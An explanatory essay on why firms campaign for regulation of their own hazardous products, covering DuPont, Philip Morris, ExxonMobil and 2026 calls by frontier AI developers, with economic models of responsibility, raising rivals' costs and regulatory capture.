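# Firms that campaigned for regulation of their own hazardous products

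## What it means for a firm to ask for its own regulation

Firms that make hazardous products such as cigarettes, pesticides and industrial chemicals usually resist regulation, because it generally makes their products more expensive to produce or harder to sell. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) note in *Lobbying for Regulations* that economists usually assume firms lobby against product standards they find restrictive.

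Some firms have lobbied for rules on their own products. DuPont, then the dominant producer of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, backed international limits on them in the 1980s. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, backed the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. The most recent examples are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published calls for limits on what their companies may build.

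People interpret these campaigns in two opposite ways. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) takes the November statements more or less at face value, to mean that the developers do not trust themselves or each other to control the technology in an unregulated race. It also quotes David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, who dismissed Anthropic's plan as "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the rules and startups cannot.

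### What counts as asking

The subject is narrow. It is a firm's public and sustained support for a binding rule on a hazard that the firm itself sells.

Voluntary codes fall outside the definition because they are not legally binding. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of each board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company may sign such a code hoping to persuade legislators that they need not act, but the same company can also ask for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and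 separately describes the steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. Only the proposals for legislation meet the definition.

Support must also be public and lasting, since a firm can easily make one favorable remark to a committee and later quietly drop its support. The leading AI developers pass this part of the test. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published by July 2026. OpenAI then asked Congress for mandatory national rules in September (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*) and repeated its concerns in November. Meta, by contrast, rejects the premise that anyone should review a model before its release, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

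Private lobbying is much harder to classify. US lobbyists must disclose the issues they work on, but their filings often leave the client's position unclear. Macedoni and Weinberger cite a filing that ends with the word "support". The client supported a Senate resolution against an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finding on greenhouse gases, and so was lobbying against regulation.

Endorsing a law already certain to pass does not count either, because the firm gives up nothing by doing so. No such law was certain when AI developers called for oversight in 2026. President Trump was leading the opposition to their calls, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and Congress had passed nothing by the end of November. DuPont is a harder case. *There's money in the air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) lists the threat of domestic regulation among the forces that shaped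 the international rules on ozone. A threatened law is not certain to pass, so DuPont still meets the definition, although the threat may help explain why it asked for regulation.

Finally, the hazard must be the firm's own. Dairy farmers who lobbied for the federal tax on margarine in 1886 do not qualify, because margarine competed with their butter. The line is less clear when a firm turns against a product that it used to sell. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once sold exclusively under patent. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, found that pesticide companies routinely seek stricter rules on their older products, whose patents have expired, to make room for newer and more expensive ones. Such a case fits the definition only if the company still sells the older product, even though it may have little left to lose.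 If the company has stopped selling it, the rule falls on makers of generic copies.

### Basic terms

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. Buyers of spray cans in the early 1970s, for example, did not pay for the damage the propellant would do to the ozone layer. Externalities are the usual economic reason for regulating a product. Cigarettes fit the idea less neatly because the smoker, who suffers most of the harm, is a party to the sale, though secondhand smoke is an externality in the strict sense.

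A fixed compliance cost is a cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with a firm's output. Macedoni and Weinberger imagine an advertising rule that obliges every cigarette company to spend about $500,000 on lawyers. That is a quarter of revenue for a company that takes in $2 million, and could bankrupt it, but it is negligible for a company that takes in $200 billion. By contrast, a firm owes an excise tax on each pack, so the tax rises with sales.

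A barrier to entry is a cost that newcomers must bear and that incumbents, the firms already in the market when a rule arrives, do not bear or have already paid. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave US limits on cotton dust in textile mills as an example. Once the large firms had paid for the equipment to comply, they stopped asking for changes to the rule, presumably because new competitors would now have to pay for it too. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, are not convinced, because inertia or broad public support for the rule could explain its survival just as well.

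Grandfathering exempts products or firms that existed before a set date from a new requirement. For instance, the federal emission standards that followed the US Clean Air Act of 1970 applied to new power plants but not to most plants already running. A grandfathered firm can support a strict rule knowing that the rule will mainly affect others.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces the laws of lower ones. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the minimum wage. A "ceiling" prevents states from going further. For example, federal law prescribes the health warnings on cigarette packs, and no state may require different ones. A firm that asks for a national rule may therefore be asking for more regulation or less, depending on what the states would otherwise do.

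Sacks alleged regulatory capture, which means that regulation has come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct US agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market and that critics accused of running a cartel for existing airlines. Scholars disagree about what counts as capture. Under the definition that Carpenter and Moss propose, the industry must have pushed regulation away from the public interest by its own "intent and action", so benefiting from a rule is not enough. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, do not require intent, only that industry influence led to an outcome contrary to the public interest.

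In public debate, "regulatory capture" nearly always refers to strict rules that keep newcomers out, a model that goes back to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. But an industry can also capture regulation by weakening it. When Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, most worried about rules that were too weak or that never arrived. One example concerned the European Union's AI Act, which applies certain rules to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation. Companies had tried to raise the threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

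### The cases

The table lists the main cases. The ExxonMobil entry draws on the company's 2022 report on its climate lobbying, which Macedoni and Weinberger cite. Large producers of vaccines, meat and toys have also backed rules on their own products, as have companies that make synthetic DNA.

| Firm | Product | Rule sought | Year | Who opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as refrigerants and propellants | International limits on production | 1986–87 | European producers and several of their governments |
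| Philip Morris | Cigarettes | FDA authority over the making and marketing of tobacco products | 2009 | R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, two smaller cigarette makers |
| ExxonMobil | Oil and gas | EPA limits on methane emissions | 2022 | Texas and other oil-producing states |
| Anthropic | Frontier AI models | Federal law on risk assessment, audits and the pace of development | 2026 | President Trump; David Sacks |
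| OpenAI | Frontier AI models | Mandatory national rules on testing, outside assessment and incident reporting | 2026 | President Trump |

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's request also included evaluations that a model would have to undergo before deployment.

### Three explanations

A firm may ask for regulation because it accepts responsibility for the harm its product does, but competitors would undercut it if it took precautions alone. It may expect the rule to raise its competitors' costs more than its own, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Or it may expect strict treatment from legislators or courts and ask for a mild rule to avoid it.

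More than one of these can be true of the same firm, and a firm can work alongside people whose motives are quite different from its own. The economist Bruce Yandle named such coalitions "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who wanted the law to stop liquor sales on Sundays and the illegal sellers who profited when it did. Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's alliance with environmental groups "the green and the greedy".

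### Motive and effect

A firm's motive for requesting a rule does not determine whether the public gains from it. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, since CFCs were becoming less profitable and it had already identified promising substitutes. They do not regret the treaty for that reason, and they want governments to look for other industries in which some producers would gain from environmental rules. Firms' self-interest can even lead to stricter rules. In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, a government that favors large firms may reduce an externality further than one that cares only about consumers. It is doubtful that consumers benefit from this, because they also bear the cost of the tougher standard.

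A firm's sincerity also does little to show whether the regulation it asks for is a good idea. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but still objects to giving him so much power over the outcome, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A well-meant rule may also be badly designed, or protect too few people to justify its cost.

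It is easy to confuse who gained from a policy with what the policy was for, and Stigler deliberately treated the two as one question. He held that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects, by finding out who gained. The economist Roger Noll saw the flaw in this. Every regulation moves income from some people to others, so researchers will always find winners, whether or not those winners had anything to do with the rule. If a firm's market share grows after Congress passes a law that the firm wanted, that is good evidence of the law's effect on competition but much weaker evidence of why the firm wanted it.

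The opposite mistake is to infer a regulation's effect from a firm's motive for supporting it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that supervised railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would become more favorable to the railroads as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected. Finding out whether the commission favored the railroads requires looking at its decisions.

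One main kind of evidence about a firm's motive is the reasons it gives in public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI worse, and mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. This account may well be honest, but a firm that wanted to burden its rivals or avoid a harsher law would have good reason to say the same. Public statements are more useful as a record of what the firm asked for, which anyone can compare with what it does when a bill is introduced.

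Internal documents are the other kind. Executives who write to colleagues about strategy usually have less need to impress outsiders, and a memo that sets out the expected gain from a rule is much stronger evidence than a press release. Such documents must still be read with care. The writer is often trying to persuade someone, as Olney was. An employee who wants a safety rule for its own sake may sell it to the board as good business, and employees of a large company want different things. Which documents historians can read also depends on luck and litigation. Lawsuits forced Philip Morris to release a vast archive of internal papers, which shows how the company discussed FDA regulation.

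No comparable archive exists for the AI developers. Wei and colleagues relied on anonymous interviews because most information about industry influence is not public, and none of the experts they approached worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. For now, anyone judging the developers' motives has to rely mostly on their public statements and the rules they propose or oppose.

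## The view that firms ask for rules because they take responsibility for harm

A firm that would be undercut if it took precautions alone has a reason to want a law requiring them, because the law would bind its competitors too.

Firms made this argument as early as 1863, when 26 Staffordshire potteries, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law on child labor. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, quotes their statement that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent the evils they deplored. The hazard was in the workplace rather than the product, but the reasoning is the same. Marx also describes a voluntary agreement among mill owners in Blackburn, who shortened working hours when the price of cotton rose, for a fixed period ending in late 1871. The wealthier owners used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small owners then urged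 their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign. By then they were trying to save their businesses, so firms may call for regulation after an agreement fails for reasons that have little to do with conscience.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply the argument to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Testing a system thoroughly takes time and money, and a company that waits may lose the advantage of being first to market. So companies may all invest too little in safety, even if they would all prefer safer products. The paper cites Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition. A company that builds safeguards against misuse bears the cost, but may gain little if it is not liable for the harm and no rule stops others from selling an unprotected version.

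The argument holds only if firms lose something by going slowly. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and wait until the regulations are clearer. A careful firm has less need for a law in such a market.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms sell the same hazardous product. A safeguard would cost each firm 10 and prevent 100 of harm to outsiders per firm. If only one firm adopts it, that firm also loses 30 in sales. Each firm gives harm to outsiders a weight of 0.2, so it would pay up to 20 to prevent 100 of harm.

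| | Cost to the firm | Harm prevented | Value of that to the firm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts the safeguard alone | 40 | 100 | 20 | −20 |
| Law requires it of both firms | 10 | 200 | 40 | +30 |

The firm will not act alone, but it will support a law. This is still true if the firm feels responsible only for its own product, because the law then costs the firm 10 and prevents harm that the firm values at 20.

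With these numbers, a firm acts alone only if it gives harm a weight above 0.4, but it supports a law at any weight above 0.05. A firm with a weight between the two will ask for regulation while continuing to sell the product without the safeguard. Continuing to sell it this way therefore does not prove that the firm is insincere, though a firm that cares nothing about the harm would behave the same way until a law passed.

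The firms could instead agree privately to adopt the safeguard. But if one firm breaks the agreement and captures the 30 in sales that the other loses, it gains 40, including the 10 it saves on the safeguard. That is more than the 20 it would pay to prevent the harm, so both firms have reason to cheat. A law with adequate penalties removes this incentive for the firms it covers, but a foreign competitor outside the law can still take the sales.

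The loss of 30 in sales also varies from market to market. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the hope that a careful company can pull its competitors up to its standard. It assumes that safety attracts customers and staff, or at least does not drive them away. If the lone adopter lost only 5 in sales, the safeguard would cost it 15 in total, and a firm that valued the benefit at 20 would adopt it without a law. It would be much harder to defend a firm that still did nothing.

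### Owners who want more than profit

This view assumes that a company can give some weight to harm. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should run a company as its owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that executives should serve the owners but deny that the owners want only money. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to reduce pollution damage by $120 would presumably want a company they own to do the same.

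Friedman answered that the company should make the money and its shareholders could then give to good causes. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only where shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. If Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines, for instance, shareholders who spend their dividends on gun control may achieve less than Walmart could by not selling the magazines.

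In their model, a shareholder votes for a clean technology over a dirty one if

weight on harm > profit given up ÷ harm avoided.

They imagine a company that can earn $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or $100 while causing none. The company would give up $50 in profit to avoid $60 of harm, so a shareholder would vote for the clean option only if they gave harm a weight of more than five sixths. Dividing the profit given up by the harm avoided also gives the threshold of 0.4 in the example above, where a lone adopter gives up 40 to avoid 100 of harm.

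Hart and Zingales present action by companies as a substitute for laws that are hard to pass, but their formula also helps to explain why shareholders might want a law. When competitors must comply too, each firm gives up less profit, and the weight shareholders must place on harm falls from 0.4 to 0.1, even if they count only the harm their own company does. The same shareholders could reasonably vote against a safeguard and for a campaign to make it compulsory. In slides from August 2019 with the same title as the paper, Zingales extends the question to lobbying and asks whether the investor Carl Icahn should abstain from lobbying even if abstaining reduces value.

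A law can also protect a safeguard from a company's future owners. Hart and Zingales describe an "amoral drift", in which a buyer who cares only about money takes over a clean company, switches it to the dirty technology and keeps the extra profit. Even shareholders who prefer the clean technology will sell, because each holds too few shares to affect the outcome. They add that US takeover law has made this harder. If the safeguard is compulsory, the buyer has nothing to gain by removing it. The Good Lobby's *The ESG endgame is lobbying* reports a similar conclusion from a think tank that works on companies' environmental and social conduct. The think tank considers reform by individual firms a failure, because competitors crush a firm that tries to be too good or its shareholders pull it back. It wants corporate leaders to lobby for better rules instead.

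Hart and Zingales do not think competition always drives out good behavior. Suppose a company can make 10 units at a cost of 6 each with the dirty technology or 8 each with the clean one. At a price of 10, going clean gives up 20 in profit. If competition pushes the price down to 7, the company can no longer produce cleanly without losing money. Its ethical choice is then to close, which gives up only the 10 in profit it would have earned by staying dirty. Restraint has become cheaper for the shareholders, though Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers and workers who would lose their jobs may disagree.

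Hart and Zingales's case of two competing firms is closer to the usual argument for a law. If one firm becomes clean and its costs rise, it may lose the whole market to a dirty competitor, which could then do a great deal of damage. If it stays dirty, it does harm that someone else might have done anyway. They leave open whether that is an acceptable excuse. Under a law that covers both firms, the owners don't have to make this choice.

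### When support is a credible signal

A firm that cares about harm and a firm that only wants to look good can issue the same press release. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) concludes that outsiders cannot detect intentions and should look for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle gives such a signal when it leaps high in front of a predator, because a slow gazelle, which would be easier to catch, cannot do the same. Bright colors are a less reliable sign that a frog is poisonous, because harmless frogs can have them too.

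A signal that can be faked can still be informative if it costs more than an insincere sender would pay. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, describes two well-known ways to incur such a cost. A sender can sink costs by spending money up front that it can't recover, or tie its hands by making a promise that will be expensive to break. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models as tying hands.

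A firm that adopts a safeguard before any law requires it spends money it cannot recover, as some makers of synthetic DNA did when they screened their orders. This is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but requiring it of every firm would be too strict a test. In the worked example, every firm with a weight below 0.4 would fail, including many that care about the harm.

Early spending does not always come from concern about harm, either. *Corporate Lobbying for Environmental Protection* (Grey, 2017) models a firm that invests in clean technology because it expects to win an emissions tax that will move customers away from its dirtier competitor. DuPont said that it was following the science when it turned against CFCs, but Grey thinks that profit was probably one of several reasons. If a law costs a firm 10 but brings it 15 in business from a weakened competitor, the firm gains 5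 overall and would support the law even if it did not care about the harm.

Support for a law has another weakness as a signal of concern for outsiders, because the firm pays nothing unless the law passes. Suppose a firm with no such concern would lose 10 under a proposed law but would earn goodwill worth 2 by endorsing it. The firm gains from endorsing the law if doing so raises the chance of passage by less than 20 percentage points. An increase of 10 points has an expected cost of 1, so the firm will endorse the law, but an increase of 50 points has an expected cost of 5, so it will keep quiet.

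A firm risks as little by endorsing a bill that has no prospect of passing as by endorsing one that is certain to pass. Support says most about a firm's sincerity when the outcome is in doubt and the firm has real influence over it. Defenders of a firm can fairly reply that it does not choose the political climate. A sincere firm would support a hopeless bill too, so such support is not a sign of bad faith, but it does little to distinguish sincere firms from the rest. The evidence of sincerity becomes stronger if the firm keeps supporting the bill as its prospects improve.

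### Whether the company stands behind its chief executive

Rosenstock points out that a sincere ethical commitment can still be useless for predicting what a company will do. The people who make it may not control the decisions needed to carry it out.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, looked for this gap in a statement issued in August 2019 by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large US companies. The signatories declared a "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders", including workers and suppliers as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved signing. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board of directors. Boards normally vote on major changes of strategy, so Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the executives did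 not expect the statement to change much.

They also read the governance guidelines of the 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's own board. Ten had amended their guidelines since the statement, but nine of those did not change the company's stated purpose. Most companies did not reply to the survey, so it would be weaker evidence without the guidelines, which support the same conclusion.

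Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's president, replied that most of the signatories believed they were already running their companies this way, so they did not need board approval. Bebchuk and Tallarita treat this as a concession that the statement committed nobody to anything new. A firm that asks for regulation can give Bolten's answer only if it already does what the law would require. If the law would force it to change its products or delay their release, one would expect the board to have discussed it. A board's approval of a compliance plan, or its instruction to the company's lobbyists to work for the bill, is much better evidence than an executive's speech.

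Bebchuk and Tallarita note that two of the Roundtable's four examples of how companies would meet their commitments were requests for government action, one of them for a higher federal minimum wage. They contrast these with benefits that the companies could provide directly. This point is less persuasive, because an employer that wants to pay more but fears being undercut has good reason to ask for a higher minimum wage, so the request could be either sincere or evasive.

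Hart and Zingales share the worry that executives may pursue their own interests under the guise of ethics, and they propose that shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. A vote to lobby for a particular rule would show that shareholders supported it. But Askell and colleagues warn against assuming that companies care only about profit. Many people in companies care what their products do, and treating companies as if they sought only profit can help make them behave that way.

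Macedoni and Weinberger's study of US lobbying reports offers a broader test. They found that larger firms were more likely to support strict rules, and used ratings of firms' environmental, social and governance records to check whether concern for reputation could explain this. The link with size was just as strong after accounting for the ratings. This is some evidence against the view that support for regulation comes from generally responsible firms, although such ratings are a crude measure of how much owners care about harm. A large firm that sincerely cares about harm also has more reason to lobby than a small one that does, because its support is more likely to change the result.

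## The view that firms ask for rules that burden their rivals

Large firms may also support strict rules because smaller competitors suffer more from them.

### Why an industry might prefer rules to money

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He rejected the common assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He treated burdensome measures, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

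Stigler thought that an industry with political influence usually does not ask for a subsidy, because new firms would enter the industry to collect it too. He estimated that US limits on oil imports cost $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. Voters let this happen because each loses too little to make it worth learning about the policy and fighting it.

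Some of his best evidence concerns trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railroads in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the 48 states, weight limits were stricter where the average rail journey was short and trucks were therefore a greater threat. The length of rail journeys, the number of farm trucks and road quality together explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

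This is good evidence that the railroads' interests affected the law, but the railroads wanted limits on another industry's product. Occupational licensing is a closer parallel, because members of a profession often seek a license for their own work. Stigler expected large and urban occupations to win licensing earlier. He admitted that the results were "not robust", because more than half of his estimates for individual occupations were statistically insignificant.

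### When a costly rule pays

Stigler was mostly concerned with what an industry gains at the expense of its customers and of firms that might enter. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, asked when one firm gains at the expense of others already in the market. They compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors close, hoping to raise prices later. The predator at first loses more money than its victims because it sells more. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if nobody closes, because competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more.

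The firm may have to raise its own costs as well. Salop and Scheffman cite the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement. The large firms relied more on machinery and the small ones more on labor, so higher wages hurt the small firms more.

In their model, a leading firm gains from a costly rule if

rise in market price > rise in the leader's average cost,

with the leader's sales held at their old level. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units sold. Scheffman and Higgins, in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, add that a rule that fails this test may still pay if the leader changes how much it sells.

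Suppose a rule costs every firm $3 million a year, and the market price then rises by 10 cents.

| | Leader | Each small rival |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold per year | 100 million | 10 million |
| Cost of the rule per unit | 3 cents | 30 cents |
| Extra revenue from the higher price | $10 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the rule | $3 million | $3 million |
| Net result before any lost sales | +$7 million | −$2 million |

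The $3 million is a fixed compliance cost. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, stress that prices depend on marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. A fixed cost does not change marginal cost, so it raises the price only by causing firms to close or stay out. Suppose there are ten small rivals, and each used to earn 20 cents a unit, or $2 million a year. Under the rule, each loses $1 million a year at the old price, so some close. The price rises as supply falls, and firms stop closing once it has risen 10 cents, because the remaining small firms then break even.

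If a rule instead adds to the cost of making each unit, the price can rise without any closures. How far it rises depends on elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. With the leader's sales held constant, Salop and Scheffman's model gives

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + demand elasticity ÷ (rivals' market share × rivals' supply elasticity)].

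Suppose the rivals have half the market, their supply elasticity is 4, and the rule adds 10 cents to their marginal cost. If demand elasticity is 0.5, the price rises by 8 cents. If demand elasticity is 2, customers cut their purchases much more as the price rises, so it rises by only 5 cents. A leader whose own average cost rises by 6 cents would want the rule in the first market and oppose it in the second.

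A rule that raises costs can benefit much of an industry, not just a single dominant firm. Leone and Jackson (1981), in *The Political Economy of Federal Regulatory Activity*, describe a hypothetical pollution rule that adds $1 or less per unit to costs at plants with 60 percent of an industry's capacity, but more than $5 at plants with another 10 percent. If the price rises by $2, plants with almost 75 percent of the capacity profit from the rule.

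Scheffman and Higgins found little convincing evidence that firms had done much damage to competition by raising rivals' costs through private means, such as buying up supplies. They made an exception for firms that use the government or the courts to exclude competitors. They also warned of false positives, because a company that makes a better product hurts its rivals too.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

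In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were occasionally afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them.

Yandle's theory of the coalition between Baptists and bootleggers explains how such rules win support. The Baptists give politicians a moral reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers supply money. Yandle argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that neither is enough alone. The Baptists also help the bootleggers after the law passes by watching for violations by the legal bars.

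The two groups disagree about details. A bootlegger wants the bars to close on Sundays but would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, since he makes his living from it. Yandle therefore expects businesses to care more about the wording of a rule than about its general aim. A company that already uses a particular pollution control, or holds the patent on it, will prefer a law that requires that equipment to one that limits pollution and lets competitors find cheaper ways to comply. Yandle also doubted that any firm had ever lobbied for a higher tax on pollution, but a clean firm might do so to hurt a dirtier rival, as in Grey's model.

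The comparison with bootleggers is imperfect because a bootlegger ignores the law and so pays nothing to comply with it. A legitimate company that asks for regulation of its own product has to comply, so it gains only if the rule benefits it by more than compliance costs.

### Ways a rule can burden competitors

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that a firm can gain from an increase in fixed costs even when a rival of the same size faces the same increase. Suppose that before fixed costs a firm would earn 36 alone in a market, 16 with one competitor and 9 with two. If fixed costs are 10, two firms can survive, each keeping 6, and a third stays out. A rule that raises fixed costs to 16 leaves neither firm any profit, so one closes and the other keeps 20. The survivor would also have gained from a larger increase, as long as fixed costs stayed below 30.

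If two firms are identical, either could be the one that closes. Hviid and Olczak argue that a competitor will expect the firm that campaigned for the rule to stay, because it would make no sense for a firm to campaign for a rule that would drive it out. This argument is weaker if firms cannot recover their fixed costs by closing, since they may then keep operating at a loss.

Useful rules can also burden a firm's rivals. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the FDA's requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. The requirement may benefit patients overall, but large drug companies can pay to meet it much more easily than small ones.

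Grandfather clauses hold existing plants to looser standards than new ones, which can shield their owners from competition. If a new plant must spend 20 cents more per unit to comply, and costs are otherwise equal, owners of old plants can raise their prices by almost 20 cents before they attract a newcomer. Stavins's *Regulating By Vintage* describes stricter standards for newer plants and products as a common feature of US environmental policy. According to Hsu (2006), when Congress exempted existing plants from new pollution controls in 1977, defenders argued that it was unfair to change the rules for plants already built and cheaper to install equipment during construction. Because there are respectable reasons for such exemptions, a grandfather clause is weak evidence that existing firms wrote the law for their own benefit.

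A newcomer usually needs advertising more than a well-known brand does, so when the law restricts advertising, customers tend to stay with the familiar brand and market shares tend to change more slowly. Marlboro was already the leading US cigarette when Philip Morris backed the 2009 tobacco law. Stigler expected a limit on mutual funds' selling expenses to slow the growth of small funds and save large ones money.

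Advertising limits can also help small firms. Salop and Scheffman point out that a company that advertises efficiently can burden its competitors by starting an advertising race, because they have to match its advertising. A limit would end the race. Whether a limit helps the leading firm depends on whether advertising mainly wins customers for new brands or defends the old ones.

Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing. This can happen when the leading firm already makes the product that meets the standard, or owns the patent on it. DuPont may have been in this position, since it worked on substitutes for CFCs.

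Suppliers can gain in the same way. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, whether they burned high-sulfur or low-sulfur coal. Yandle counts eastern U.S. producers of high-sulfur coal among the winners. Power companies could no longer avoid the cost of a scrubber by buying low-sulfur coal from the West, so western coal lost much of its advantage.

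Licensing is the most direct barrier to entry, because it is illegal to operate without a license. Stigler observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking and bus companies fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 15,923 in 1959, even though trucks were carrying far more freight. Companies were still filing more than 5,000 applications a year when Stigler wrote. Mergers might have reduced the number of companies anyway, but so many applications suggest that plenty of firms were willing to enter.

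A rule that limits output can raise every existing firm's profits. Suppose ten firms each sell 10 million units at $1.00, and each unit costs 90 cents to make. Each firm earns $1 million. If a rule cuts everyone's sales by 10 percent and the price rises to $1.10, each firm sells 9 million units at a profit of 20 cents and earns $1.8 million. The firms could not legally agree to such a cut themselves, and each would be tempted to cheat if they did. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, applied this reasoning to pollution rules. Under such a limit, customers bear the burden, and so do newcomers if it keeps them out.

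Yandle's example is the timber company Weyerhaeuser. It restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to protect the northern spotted owl, while similar restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's profit in the first quarter of 1992 was 81 percent higher than a year earlier. Weyerhaeuser gained from the restrictions, but its profits alone do not show that it campaigned for them.

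### Why the strategy can fail

The leader may lose more from lower sales than it gains from the higher price. In the example with the $3 million rule, suppose the leader used to earn 50 cents a unit above the cost of making it. It now earns 60 cents, so losing about 12 million of its 100 million sales would wipe out the $7 million gain. If it used to earn $1.50 a unit, losing about 4 million sales would be enough. The more a firm earns on each unit, the smaller the drop in sales that would wipe out its gain.

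The leader may pick up customers from rivals that close, so it will not necessarily lose sales. The risk of losing sales is greatest where customers can easily switch to a different kind of product or do without. In the extreme case of Salop and Scheffman's formula, demand is so elastic that the price cannot rise, and the leader absorbs the cost of the rule.

Legislators or regulators may also make the rule stricter later. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that an amendment will turn the leader's gain of $7 million a year into a loss of $40 million. On average, the leader would then lose $2.4 million a year by supporting the original rule. Stigler acknowledged that regulation gives outsiders a say in an industry's decisions, and cited the railroads' difficulty in closing unprofitable lines. Even without an amendment, a rule can come to harm the firm it once helped. Yandle describes how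 regulation protected AT&T's telephone monopoly but kept the company out of newer fields that its own inventions had helped to create. Those fields eventually offered better prospects than the protected business.

This objection is strongest against a firm that asks for a new agency with broad powers. It is weaker when the firm asks for a narrow technical standard that it already meets, or when it expects to make enough money before the rules change.

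Rivals can lobby against the rule. In the same example, the ten small rivals each lose $2 million a year, whether they close or keep operating at break-even. Together they would spend up to $20 million a year to stop a rule that is worth only $7 million to the leader. The leader would outspend them only if there were no more than three of them, or if they failed to organize because each hoped the others would pay. Stigler also found that small firms often do better in politics than their size would suggest. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 percent.

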